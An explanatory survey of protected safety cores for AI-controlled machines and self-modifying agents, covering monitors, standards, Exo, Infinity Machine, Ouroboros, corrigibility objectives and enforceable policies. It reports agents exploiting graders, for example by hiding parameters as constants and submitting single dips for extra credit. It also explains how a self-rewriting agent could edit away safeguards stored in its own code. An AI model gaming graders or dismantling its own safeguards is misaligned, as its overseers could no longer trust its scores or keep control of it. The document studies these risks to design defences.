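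The attack was also mild, as Nesti and colleagues admit. It changed the network's commands but didn't try to break out of the rich domain, so it tested the speed limits but not the isolation. The paper reports individual runs, with no success rate over many trials. The rover's core is also fairly large because its safe domain contains Linux and ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Three of the seven authors have financial ties to Accelerat, the company that makes CLARE.

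### The perception problem

The braking rule works only if the gap is measured correctly. If a neural network fails to detect a parked lorry and outputs 200 m of clear road, the decision module will compare 200 m with 36.4 m and let the car drive on. A monitor that relies on the neural network's output is therefore subject to the same errors. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard Simplex designs have this flaw. The safety controller is verified, but it uses distances and positions that other software computes from raw sensor data, so the trusted computing base must include that other software too.

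One solution is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception, as Nesti and colleagues did with LiDAR. This worked in an indoor corridor, but in snow the laser beams bounce off snowflakes. If the monitor brakes whenever 10% of the LiDAR points are close, snow can stop the car on an empty road, yet the monitor will miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. With a 90% threshold, the monitor will ignore snow but miss many real obstacles. Software that can tell snow from obstacles solves this, but may be too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot be verifiable, prevent avoidable collisions and avoid needless braking all at once.

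#### Certified Control

Their answer, Certified Control, makes the main controller prove to the monitor that its proposed action is safe. This takes advantage of the fact that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. To drive on through snow, the car goes through these steps:

1. The LiDAR signs its readings, so that no other component can alter them unnoticed.
2. The main controller, which may use neural networks, removes the readings that it believes are snowflakes.
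3. It sends the monitor a certificate that contains the proposed action and the remaining readings.
4. The monitor checks that every reading is at least the car's stopping distance away. It also checks that the readings cover the whole lane, with no large gaps between them.
5. If the certificate passes, the car drives on. If not, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

Each reading shows that a laser beam travelled the measured distance without hitting anything. Enough readings close together show that no obstacle above a certain size is within the stopping distance. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes the branch's readings, it leaves a gap and the certificate fails. A hijacked controller can leave out readings but cannot invent them, because they are signed. The signatures must also cover the time of each reading, or the controller could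 reuse old readings of an empty road.

The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates when only confetti was ahead. When the researchers made the controller wrongly filter out the cables, the monitor rejected the certificates.

The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the controller software that produces the certificates has 2,162, although 2,064 of those belong to two general-purpose libraries. A monitor that filtered snow itself would still need similar code, and someone would have to verify it. The researchers proved by hand that a version of the 32-line monitor meets its specification. They also used an automated prover to confirm, for up to 100 LiDAR points, that a valid certificate rules out obstacles above the minimum size.

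The guarantee covers only obstacles that are both wide enough and tall enough, so a thin pole could fit between the sensor readings. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It still depends on the sensors, the brakes and the low-level control software working correctly. If a bug in the main controller produces a bad certificate, the car can stop on a clear road, which could be dangerous on a motorway. The method also needs a controller that can produce evidence for its decisions, which a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands doesn't do.

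### When the world doesn't match the model

Even with perfect perception, the core relies on a model of how the machine moves. The braking rule is correct for a car that can slow down at 6 m/s², but ice, worn tyres or a steep hill can make that number wrong. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between a designer's model of the environment and the real world the "reality gap".

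ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, checks for this gap while the machine is running. It starts from a proof of a statement of the form P → [α]Q, which means that if *P* is true at the start, then *Q* is true after every possible run of the model *α* (Platzer 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*). For the car, *P* could say that the car is far enough from the obstacle, *α* could describe the controller and the car's motion, and *Q* could say that the car hasn't hit the obstacle. Researchers have used KeYmaera X, the program that checks these proofs, on ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

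ModelPlex uses the proved model to generate a monitor and a proof that the monitor is correct. The monitor compares successive measurements with what the model allows. It can check whether the proof covers the controller's command and whether the machine then moved as the model predicted. If either check fails, the proof no longer applies, and the system switches to a fallback.

In the car example, a tenth of a second of full braking should reduce the speed by at least 0.6 m/s. If it falls by only 0.4 m/s, the road is more slippery than assumed. The monitor can detect this only once the car is braking hard. If the learned controller kept control down to the 36.4 m limit and then accelerated until the next check, a car that can brake at only 4 m/s² would hit the obstacle at about 11.7 m/s (42 km/h). Detecting the mismatch shows that the core's guarantee has failed, but doesn't give the car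 more room to stop. The core could still steer around the obstacle, if its fallback allows that, or drive more slowly for the rest of the journey.

Designers can reduce such surprises by using a model that allows a range of behaviour. For example, Platzer's models can leave open what the car in front will do, and the proof must then cover every possibility. A wider range makes a mismatch less likely but forces the car to drive more cautiously.

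The same monitors can protect a machine while its controller is still learning. Platzer describes work with Nathan Fulton that places a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error, inside a "verified safety sandbox". As long as the model is accurate, the learner can try only actions that the proof covers. When the machine's behaviour departs from the model, a related method steers the machine back towards conditions that the model describes well. This is sensible, but the original proof doesn't guarantee that it will work.

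### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

A software core can have bugs, so many machines also have hardware interlocks, which are physical devices or circuits that block a dangerous action whatever the software does. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, shows the danger of leaving them out. It could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was safe only when the target was in place.

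An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent a dangerous combination. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of the protection. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, killing at least three of them.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two of the flaws in the machine's software. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected this within about eight seconds, the program could miss part of the correction and fire the strong beam without the target. The program also checked the position of the equipment only when a stored number wasn't zero. It added one to this number on every pass, but the largest value it could store was 255, so on every 256th pass the number returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

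The Therac-20's software also contained the first flaw, but there it only blew fuses because the hardware stopped the beam. Years of safe use were therefore evidence that the interlocks worked, but little evidence about the safety of the software, which the manufacturer went on to reuse. Engineers could make the same mistake with a learned controller. A robot that has never hurt anyone while a Simplex core monitored it might still be unsafe without the core. Engineers should check how often the core had to intervene before they consider removing it.

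### What the safety standards require

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the term "freedom from interference" for much of what isolation has to achieve. It means that a failure in one component cannot cause a failure in another that would violate a safety requirement. For software, the standard groups the dangers into three kinds:

- **Timing and execution.** A neural network uses so much processor time that the braking check runs late.
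- **Memory.** A bug in the entertainment system overwrites the value that the core uses for the car's braking.
- **Exchange of information.** The core receives a speed reading that is late, damaged or from the wrong sender.

The standard has four levels of rigour, from A to D, and more dangerous failures require a higher level. If components with different levels share a computer, the developer has to build all of them to the highest of those levels or show that the less rigorous ones cannot interfere with the others. Building a large neural network and the Linux system beneath it to level D would be extremely hard. Freedom from interference lets developers concentrate on the core, which makes a design like Simplex practical on a shared computer.

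Freedom from interference doesn't rule out everything that could disable the core. If one faulty LiDAR feeds both the neural network and the monitor, both may miss an obstacle, even though neither has interfered with the other. ISO 26262 defines a stronger property, independence, that includes protection against such shared causes. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers accidents that happen when nothing has broken, for example because a working perception system fails to recognise an unusual object.

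ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses AI in safety-related systems more generally. It distinguishes between using AI to perform a safety function and using a conventional safety function to protect people from a machine that AI controls. Simplex is an example of the second approach, which is easier to justify because established methods can verify the conventional part. The report describes supervisors that keep an AI system's behaviour within fixed limits, and mechanisms that detect a problem and switch to an alternative. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

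For aircraft, ASTM F3269 comes closest to describing Simplex. It covers "complex functions", those that developers cannot assure by conventional means, whether or not they involve machine learning. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if the complex function is about to take the aircraft outside its safe limits. An input manager supplies the monitor with data. Developers have to assure the monitor, switch, recovery function and input manager to the level that the aircraft's safety requires, but the complex function can have a lower level of assurance. Including the input manager matters for the perception problem, because a developer who takes the monitor's data from a neural network has to justify relying on that network too.

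## Can a system that rewrites itself keep a part it cannot change?

A system that rewrites itself can keep a part it cannot change if it has no write access to that part. A safeguard inside code the system can edit lasts only until an edit changes or removes it.

Suppose the cloud agent may edit its own harness, and the harness contains a line that blocks the deletion of stored data unless an engineer approves it. The engineers could add a function that rejects any edit to that line. But the function is also in the harness, so the agent could edit the function and then the line. A second function to protect the first would have the same weakness.

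### The self-reference argument

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, turn this problem into a theorem. They consider a program that improves itself by repeating a cycle:

1. The program reads its own source code.
2. It simulates that code for at most *T* steps.
3. An evaluator scores the simulation.
4. A modifier uses the score to write a new version of the code.
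5. The new version runs and starts the cycle again.

The next version of the code is e′ = M(V(f_T(e))), where *e* is the current code, *f_T* the simulation, *V* the evaluator and *M* the modifier.

Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in computability theory, guarantees that such a program can exist. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself and anything more, so the program stores a compact description of its code together with a routine that expands it.

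The program has a kernel that runs the cycle, a block of settings that names the evaluator and modifier, and spare room for other data. According to the theorem, it can reach any source code at all through a finite series of versions, and every version before the last is still a working self-improver. The kernel is the awkward part to replace because it does the replacing, but three edits are enough:

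1. Write the new kernel into the spare room, where it does nothing yet.
2. Change the settings so that the next version starts from the new kernel.
3. Overwrite the old kernel, which no longer runs.

Any safety rule written into the source can therefore be removed by some series of edits. An evaluator that vetoes such edits doesn't prevent this, because its code is also in the source. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only something outside the program, such as the software that runs it, the hardware or an institution, can preserve a rule unconditionally.

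The proof supports a weaker claim than the theorem makes. It uses a program whose evaluator accepts everything and whose modifier tries every possible text in turn. But a program whose modifier always returns the code unchanged also fits the definition, and it will never reach anything new. The proof does show that nothing in the layout of the code blocks a change. It doesn't show how likely a real system is to remove a safeguard, and an agent with a careful evaluator might keep one for years.

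The safeguard then depends on the evaluator judging every edit correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible new version, whether it meets a given performance goal. An evaluator can still refuse every edit it cannot prove acceptable, though it will also reject some good ones. Limiting the simulation to *T* steps also makes the evaluator's task possible, but it will then miss a harmful change that takes effect at step *T* + 1.

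### Do real agents meet the theorem's conditions?

The program in the theorem can read and rewrite all of itself, but today's agents can't. An agent can edit its harness, which is text, but the model consists of numerical weights. Zhang and colleagues cite the Gödel Agent, a research system that rewrites its own harness but not the model the harness calls. They found no established evidence that any deployed model can read and control its own weights, which are far larger than the text a model can take in at once.

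The harness also runs on an operating system that controls which files the harness can write to. If the deletion rule is in a file that belongs to a different user account, no series of edits to the harness can change the rule, unless the agent finds a flaw in the operating system. The theorem covers only the files the agent can edit, so the argument rules out putting a protected core in those files but not elsewhere.

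However, an agent that cannot edit the rule directly may be able to edit the startup script that loads it, or may hold a password that lets it edit either one. Designers therefore have to consider everything the agent could change with all its tools and credentials, which may be much more than the folder they meant it to edit.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in calling human and institutional oversight the only outside boundary available at present. Their own result includes software and hardware as alternatives, and engineers have already built software boundaries of this kind.

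### Exo: two rules and a proof

In Exo, the agent runtime by Krentsel and colleagues, the editable part of the harness is called the executor. The executor includes even the agent's procedure for deciding when to improve itself. The protected layer beneath it holds the history, earlier versions of stored data, the credentials, the interface to the sandbox, and a guardian that controls whether a new executor may run.

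Krentsel and colleagues describe the whole system at step *t* by three things: its stored data *d*, its sandbox *e* and the executor in use, *π*. A protected mechanism *K* carries out each operation *a* that the executor chooses:

s_t = (d_t, e_t, π_t)

s_{t+1} = K(s_t, a_t)

Two rules limit what *K* may do. The first protects the history *H*, the record of messages, tool calls, results and changes of executor:

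H(d_t) ≤ H(d_{t+1})

Here ≤ means that the new history begins with the old one. If the history has 500 entries now, then after the next operation it will still start with those 500 entries in the same order, possibly followed by new ones. The agent can change its memory and working files, but Exo keeps the earlier versions.

The other rule governs replacement. When the agent proposes a new executor π′, the guardian *G* returns 1 to accept it or 0 to refuse:

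π_{t+1} = π′ if G(s_t, π′) = 1, and π_t otherwise

In the cloud example, the agent might rewrite the tool that fetches server logs and ask Exo to activate the new version. If the guardian rejects it, the old executor keeps working and the history records the attempt. If the guardian approves it, the new executor takes over mid-task with the same history and sandbox.

The proof that the agent cannot erase its history is an induction, which shows that a property holds at the start and that no single step can break it:

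- **Start.** The initial state obeys the history rule.
- **Step.** Suppose the rule holds after *t* operations. The next operation has to go through *K*, and *K* permits only operations that preserve the history, even when they replace the executor. So the rule also holds after *t* + 1 operations.
- **Result.** The rule holds after any finite number of operations.

This argument does not depend on how the agent chooses its edits, so the guarantee covers a hostile agent as well as a careless one. The same reasoning applies to executors. If the first executor has property *C*, and the guardian accepts only code that has *C*, then every executor has *C* when Exo installs it.

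The protection depends mostly on the assumption that every operation on protected data goes through *K*. An administrator account with unlimited power to delete files would violate that assumption. Exo's development configuration, which leaves files broadly writable, doesn't enforce the rules at all.

#### What the guardian checks

By default, the guardian checks only that the new code builds, meaning that the computer can turn it into a runnable program. So *C* is "this code builds", and the second induction guarantees only that. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that a successful build doesn't show that the code is correct or an improvement.

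They list further limits:

- If an executor hangs, something else needs the authority to stop it and start a fallback.
- Restoring an earlier version doesn't undo effects outside Exo, such as a sent e-mail.
- Exo stores credentials outside the sandbox, but the model may still see them if its tools are allowed to read them.
- Some sandbox snapshots leave out the memory of running programs.

A stronger guardian could run the new version in a copy of the environment, or ask a language model or a person to inspect it. These checks take longer, and a guardian that judges behaviour will sometimes accept bad code. Krentsel and colleagues leave these stronger checks to future work.

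It is also unclear how much code a reviewer would have to trust, because the paper doesn't report how much of the 20,000-line core runtime consists of protected mechanisms.

#### What self-editing saved

Krentsel and colleagues compared Exo with a version that started with the same policy but could not edit itself. AppWorld consists of user requests involving everyday applications, SREGym consists of faults in live online services, and the coding tasks are repairs to two software projects.

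| Measure | Without self-editing | Exo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, cost per new task | $0.359 | $0.141 | −61% |
| AppWorld, total cost including learning | $57.36 | $32.70 | −43% |
| SREGym, cost per new fault | $0.892 | $0.584 | −35% |
| Coding, cost per repair including learning | $0.507 | $0.436 | −14% |

Success rates were the same on AppWorld (96.9%) and on the coding tasks (100%), and comparable on SREGym. Most of the savings came from tools that the agent built once and reused. In the online game RuneScape, for example, the agent wrote a tool that carried out a series of fighting moves without calling the model each time. It finished combat training for $3.71, compared with $7.26 and $7.95 for two other harnesses, Codex and Pi. Each harness was run only once.

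Self-editing didn't always reduce costs. On the game's quests, which share few steps, Exo spent $0.28 per point, compared with $0.24 for Codex and $0.21 for Pi. A smaller model, gpt-5-mini, made few edits on AppWorld and didn't reuse its tools on new tasks, so it saved almost nothing.

These results explain why people want agents to edit their harnesses, but they don't show that the protected layer withstands attack, because no agent in the reported experiments tried to erase its history or get a harmful executor past the guardian. One edit does show why the history rule is useful. During combat training, the agent changed its harness so that the model saw only the last four summaries of its earlier turns. With ordinary storage, an edit like that could have deleted the rest, but Exo prevents the agent from deleting history it no longer reads.

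### Infinity Machine: a grader out of reach

A more demanding test for new code is whether it improves the agent's performance, but this requires that the agent cannot change its own grades. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent built around this principle. The agent works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit for a known task.

The editable part, called the genome, contains the agent's prompts, tools, skills and learned lessons, and the procedure for proposing edits to them. The kernel contains the graders, the hidden test data, the budget and the version history. Under Ganesan's rule, the genome should hold anything the agent may legitimately want to change, and the kernel should hold anything that would let the agent change its own grade.

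An edit to the genome takes effect only if it passes several checks:

- It changes at most 12 files, all in the genome, and leaves every kernel file identical to the last byte.
- Performance doesn't fall by more than 0.03 on either the tasks used for development or a separate set held back for testing.
- The new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run as the old one.
- If performance rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it.

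The rule about large gains is sensible because a sudden, large jump in an agent's score is at least as likely to come from a fault in the grader as from a breakthrough.

This gate has much stricter requirements for new code than Exo's default guardian does, but only one change that the system derived from its own experience has reached it, a set of four lessons from earlier runs. The lessons raised the score on development tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the held-back score at 1.000, but they made the agent 2.02 times as expensive, so the gate rejected them. All the system's discoveries therefore came from the genome it started with. One rejected edit is very little evidence of how the gate would hold up over hundreds of edits.

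#### Exploiting a grader without touching it

The agents couldn't edit the graders, but they could find mistakes in them. One task was to build a neural network that adds ten-digit numbers with as few adjustable parameters as possible. In two and a half minutes, an agent reached a count of one by writing four other parameters into the program as constants, which the grader didn't count. Under a stricter count, the network had five parameters.

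In another task, agents searched telescope data for the repeated dips in a star's brightness that a passing planet causes. The grader also gave credit for single dips, so one agent submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs. It wrote openly in its notebook that these would earn the extra credit.

Ganesan counts four such episodes and reports that two graders stayed exploitable for a full round before he repaired them. Of the 104 runs in these campaigns, 39 beat the solution they started from, but in eight of those, some or all of the gain came from graders he later corrected. He saw no attempt to read the hidden data or escape the sandbox, although he didn't search the records systematically.

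A grader that can be fooled is more dangerous when its grades decide which version of the agent is kept. A version that is good at fooling the grader would then replace one that is good at the task, and would propose the next edits. In Infinity Machine, no edit passed the gate, so no version was replaced.

Ganesan also let agents write the graders in three trial runs. The kernel tested each grader on cases with known answers, a second agent tried to fool it, and a third checked the final result without seeing the grader. In one run the grader ranked worse solutions higher, and none of the checks caught the error. They tested whether the grader accepted valid solutions, but not whether it ranked them correctly.

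### Ouroboros: principles and reviewers

Ouroboros, the self-editing agent by Razzhigaev and colleagues, relies more on review. The agent may propose changes to nearly all of its own code, and each change goes through the same steps. After automatic checks, the system takes a fingerprint of the proposed change, and a panel of language models reviews the change. The system then compares the fingerprint again, so the agent cannot swap in different code after the review. If too few reviewers respond, the change cannot count as approved.

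The agent's owner chooses how far it may go:

- In **light** mode, the agent cannot edit its own code.
- In **advanced** mode, it can make ordinary edits, but the files that govern it stay protected.
- In **pro** mode, it can edit even those files if the change passes review.

A separate setting decides whether another reviewer examines each change against the entire codebase or skips that step.

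The five protected principles give reviewers a standard. One requires the agent to accept shutdown and replacement by its operator, and another requires review of any self-modification. In pro mode, the panel does most of the enforcement, and its members can share the agent's blind spots, as Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge. The code that organises the reviews is also in the repository the agent edits. This resembles the case in the self-reference argument, because an edit that weakens the review process has to pass full review only once.

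The emergency stop and the spending limit come closer to a protected core than the principles do. A supervisor outside the editable code reads the operator's stop command before the agent can handle it, then ends all the agent's processes. The spending limit is also outside that code, and the agent's ordinary tools cannot raise it.

Ouroboros reports more sustained self-editing than Exo or Infinity Machine. One instance, called Hope, ran for 161 days to August 2026 and talked with about 3,600 people. Its code changed 1,085 times, and the agent wrote about 94% of the changes. When people complained that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. Reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent attempted changes, but that figure doesn't show how many bad changes got through. Measuring that would require planting bad changes and counting how many the reviewers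 approved.

Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case in which the agent resisted shutdown. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because it comes from a single agent and nobody tried to make it resist. Ouroboros's high benchmark scores don't add to this evidence, since the researchers froze the code before those tests.

### Can the core live inside the model?

Exo, Infinity Machine and Ouroboros do not change the model's weights. If a future system could retrain its own model, its designers might want to protect part of the model itself.

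Countermind, Schwarz's conceptual design, proposes a system that can modify some parts of itself but not others. It divides the model's knowledge into "semantic clusters", such as programming in Python or genetics. The system may modify itself only within non-critical clusters, and its basic knowledge and reasoning are in protected layers that it may not change. One module learns from attacks and proposes changes to the security policy, and another, which holds the fixed principles, can veto them.

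To keep the model within its permitted clusters, Countermind would alter the model's internal state as it writes each word or part of a word:

y′ = αy + (1 − α)Py

Here *y* is the list of numbers that makes up the internal state, and *P* keeps only the part in permitted clusters. Setting *α* to 0 removes everything from forbidden clusters, while setting it to 0.2 lets a fifth of the forbidden part through, which may be necessary to keep the model's answers useful.

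Schwarz presents the design with a plan for evaluating it, so whether the protected layers would work is an open question. They depend on clusters that engineers can tell apart, but Schwarz allows that clusters may overlap. If they do, an edit to an unprotected cluster can also change a protected one. He argues that the method controls what the model may think about, but it acts only on the model's last few processing layers, so earlier ones could still work with forbidden concepts. The formula also runs in software around the model, and the agent must not be able to edit that software, so the core is again outside the model.

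Older experiments on weights also give reason for doubt. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that make a chat model refuse harmful requests. Removing about 3% of the weights damaged the model's safety while leaving it about as useful as before, which suggests that safety behaviour was partly localised. But when they froze those weights, a small amount of further training on the rest could still make the model unsafe. Locking the weights that produce a behaviour therefore doesn't preserve it if training can change the other weights to bypass them.

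#### Protecting an objective

Another idea is to give the agent an objective that favors keeping the safeguard. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a classic theoretical example. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change serves its present goal better than leaving the code alone. It would therefore keep its goal unless it could prove that changing it would better serve that same goal. Zhang and colleagues point out that the machine's axioms are still stored in code it can rewrite. The protection comes from how the machine evaluates changes, and nothing physically prevents them.

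Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate objectives in place of one. (A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.) In order of priority, they are:

1. Defer to human instructions.
2. Keep the off-switch accessible.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large side effects.
5. Do the assigned task.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. For instance, if the agent loses 10 points for ignoring a shutdown request and can gain at most 5 from everything else, no task justifies ignoring the request. This works only if the value of the task has an upper limit, because otherwise a big enough reward could outweigh any penalty.

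Keeping the objectives separate prevents good performance on a task from offsetting a breach of safety, which can happen under the usual practice of training a model on a single combined score. Nayebi proves that the ranking produces corrigible behaviour in a formal game about an off-switch. The result extends to agents that create other agents. It also tolerates small errors in learning and planning, but it then limits the probability of a violation instead of ruling one out.

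The proof assumes an agent that has these objectives and acts on them. It doesn't show how to put them into a language model, or how to check that training has done so. It also doesn't protect them from outside interference, since an attacker who can change the weights doesn't need the agent's cooperation. Nayebi proves that no general method can determine whether an agent altered in this way will ever stop being corrigible, although a check over a limited number of steps is possible. A ranked objective could usefully make an agent less inclined to attack its core, but the core still needs a barrier.

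### Restoring an earlier version

Restoring an earlier version of an agent may not undo a change for the worse if the agent has stored memories since then. In a 2026 experiment, restoring an agent's self-description didn't restore its earlier behaviour once memories had accumulated. A likely reason is that the model reads its memories together with the self-description, so the memories keep influencing what it does.

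Hope, for example, had built up 227 megabytes of memory by August 2026. The agent could behave quite differently than it did on the first day even if its constitution were word for word the same. A core that protects only the text of an agent's principles would not detect this difference.

Exo can restore the executor, the stored data and the sandbox separately. This is useful after a faulty edit, because restoring only the executor lets the agent keep what it has learned. After a manipulation, however, restoring only the executor leaves any planted memories in place, so the operator also needs to restore the memory to a date before the manipulation began. Exo keeps the old versions that make this possible, but someone has to work out the date.

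### Who may update the core?

Any mistakes in a core that nobody could change would be permanent. Ganesan had to repair his graders several times, and the cloud company's rules will need to change when it opens a second shop or hires new engineers. Somebody must be able to make such changes, but not the agent itself.

Krentsel and colleagues suggest that the agent could still propose new tests for the guardian when it discovers failures, while someone else authorises any change to the standard that new code must meet. Changes to the core also needed the operator's signed consent in the Unfireable Safety Kernel's test of 1,000 self-modifications. Zhang and colleagues recommend a human veto, regular outside audits and duties that the people responsible cannot delegate to software.

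For the cloud company, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Propose.** Anyone, including the agent, may suggest a change and give reasons.
2. **Build.** An engineer builds the new core on a machine that the agent cannot reach, from source code that a reviewer has read.
3. **Test.** The engineer runs the old and new cores on the same recorded requests and examines every request on which they disagree. The tests include some that the agent has never seen.
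4. **Approve.** Two named people sign the new version with keys that neither the agent nor the core holds.
5. **Install.** A small loader outside both the agent and the core checks the signatures. It also refuses any version older than the present one, so that nobody can bring back a core with a known flaw.
6. **Record.** The log, with a copy outside the company's servers, shows who approved what.

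Comparing the two cores in the third step matters because the people who approve a change are likely to read its description more closely than its code. If a change described as "support for the new shop" also lets through requests to delete data, the comparison can show this, provided the recorded requests include a deletion request that the old core refused.

The loader and the signing keys now belong to the trusted computing base. Someone has to be able to replace them too, for instance when an employee with a key leaves. If another automatic system controlled those replacements, someone would have to be able to replace that system as well, so final authority has to rest with people and with an arrangement that doesn't run on the agent's machines.

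One engineer should be able to stop the agent or withdraw a permission immediately, because a mistake would only interrupt service for some hours. Granting a permission or restarting the agent after an emergency stop should require two engineers. If the old core has a dangerous flaw and the new one isn't ready, one engineer can stop the agent and leave it off until a second engineer signs off.

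## What can a core guarantee, and how is the guarantee proved?

A core can block an agent's actions, so it can guarantee that certain things never happen. It usually can't guarantee that anything useful happens, because that also depends on how good the agent is at its job. Engineers can sometimes prove rigorously that a core prevents something, but the proof covers only a precisely stated rule and holds only while its assumptions are true.

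### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only stop the program. He counts security kernels, reference monitors and firewalls among such monitors. The monitor knows what the program has done and what it is about to do, but not what it will do later or what it would have done with different inputs. An enforceable rule therefore has to meet three conditions:

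- The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call this kind of rule a safety property. The term has little to do with danger, so "the program never prints the letter q" is a safety property too.

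Take the payment assistant and the rule "no payment above 1,000 without approval". The monitor keeps a list of approved payments that the agent hasn't made yet, and handles each event as follows:

1. When a manager approves a payment, the monitor adds it to the list.
2. When the agent requests a payment of 1,000 or less, the monitor allows it.
3. When the agent requests a larger payment, the monitor looks for it on the list. If it is there, the monitor removes it and allows the payment. If not, the monitor stops the agent.

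Suppose the agent pays 400 for paper. A manager then approves an invoice for 2,500, and the agent pays it. Next, the agent tries to send 3,000 to another supplier. The list is now empty, so this payment would break the rule. The monitor can detect this before any money leaves. If the payment did go out, an approval the next morning wouldn't undo the violation.

The rule "the agent eventually completes the task" is different because the monitor can never identify a step that breaks it. An agent that has worked for six hours without success might still finish in the next minute. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the task stays unfinished. A rule that something good must eventually happen is called a liveness property.

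Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. "The agent finishes within an hour" is violated at a definite time, but the monitor can't prevent the violation, because time keeps passing after it stops the agent. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program just before the limit, although the user still doesn't get the resource.

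A monitor cannot directly enforce a rule about secrets because such a rule compares runs, and the monitor observes only one. Whether a message leaks a password depends on whether the agent would have written something else if the password had been different. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example that a program may send nothing after it has read a file, but this also blocks many harmless messages. Designers can keep making a rule stricter without losing the original guarantee, until it permits nothing.

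Enforceable rules are at least easy to combine, because an action that must pass several such monitors has to satisfy all their rules.

### When the core can alter actions

Most of the cores described so far refuse a bad request and let the agent try something else. Schneider argues that this does not materially change which rules a core can enforce. A core can enforce more rules if it can hold actions back and release them later, or carry out actions of its own.

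Schneider describes a seller's program that should deliver a service after a customer pays. A monitor can stop the program from doing anything else before it delivers, but the program can still keep the money and do nothing. If the core controls the payment and holds it until the service has been delivered, no customer pays without receiving the service. This works only if the seller is willing to deliver before receiving the money.

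The safe fallback in a vehicle is an example of a core that adds actions. The braking rule can guarantee that the car stops in time because the core operates the brakes itself. However, the core must then contain working code for every action it guarantees. Braking is simple enough for this, but to guarantee that a failing web shop gets repaired, the core would need to be able to repair it, and the company would have to trust the complicated software that it wanted to keep outside the core.

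### What a kernel can secure alone

Rushby (1989) asked in *Kernels for Safety?* whether a security kernel could also ensure other properties, particularly safety. He concluded that it can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it shouldn't. The guarantee does not extend to faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should.

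A kernel controls other programs mainly by limiting what they can do. If the only way to delete a disk is a kernel operation that requires approval, no program can delete a disk without approval. But the kernel can't make a program request a deletion when one is needed. It also can't ensure that people perform a step well, even when it enforces the order of the steps. For example, if it requires an engineer's approval before a deletion, the engineer may still approve the request without reading it.

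Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, sets out two conditions for a kernel of Rushby's type. The rule may refer only to things that the kernel controls, and nothing that happens outside the kernel may be able to make the rule false. Ammann writes the second condition as

∀α ∈ op*: P(α)

Here *P* is the rule, and *op\** is the set of all sequences of operations inside or outside the kernel. The rule must hold after every sequence.

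Ammann's kernel checks that a controller's commands to a set of traffic lights follow three rules. At least one of any two conflicting directions must be red, a light must be yellow for long enough before it turns red, and conflicting lights must have been red for long enough before a light turns green. Reviewers can establish that the lights follow these rules without checking the rest of the controller, which can have over 10 megabytes of source code. They would have to check that code as well to establish that a waiting driver will eventually get a green light.

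The kernel controls the commands but not the lamps, so a short circuit could show green in two conflicting directions even if every command was correct. Traffic lights therefore have a separate hardware unit that checks the signals and switches to a flashing mode if they conflict. That unit enforces only a general minimum delay of 2.6 seconds. If an engineer has set 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red at a junction, the hardware unit would accept a total delay of 5 seconds, while the kernel would correctly reject it. Ammann recommends using both the kernel and the hardware unit.

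Ammann calls safety purely a property of the whole system, and a similar division applies to the agent that runs a company's cloud servers:

| Promise | What it depends on besides the core |
|---|---|
| The provider receives no deletion request without an engineer's approval | Nothing else, if only the core can send requests |
| The engineer approves only sensible deletions | The engineer's judgement |
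| The company never loses stored data | The provider's disks, staff and backups |
| The shop is back online within ten minutes of a failure | The agent's skill and the provider's service |

### Why "do no harm" is not yet a rule

A monitor can use only the current step and the information it has stored to make a decision. The core in the cloud example can recognise a request to delete disk 7, but the harm from deleting it depends on whether anyone needs the data, whether a backup exists and what the company will want next month. Harm can also come from inaction, such as leaving a failed server switched off.

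To get an enforceable rule, the company has to replace "harm" with something the core can observe:

1. It chooses a particular harm, such as losing customers' orders.
2. It describes this harm in terms of requests and facts available to the core. For example, the core could require approval to delete any disk that the shop has used in the past 30 days.
3. It finds every operation that has the same effect. The agent could keep the disk but overwrite all its files, or shorten the time for which the provider keeps backups.

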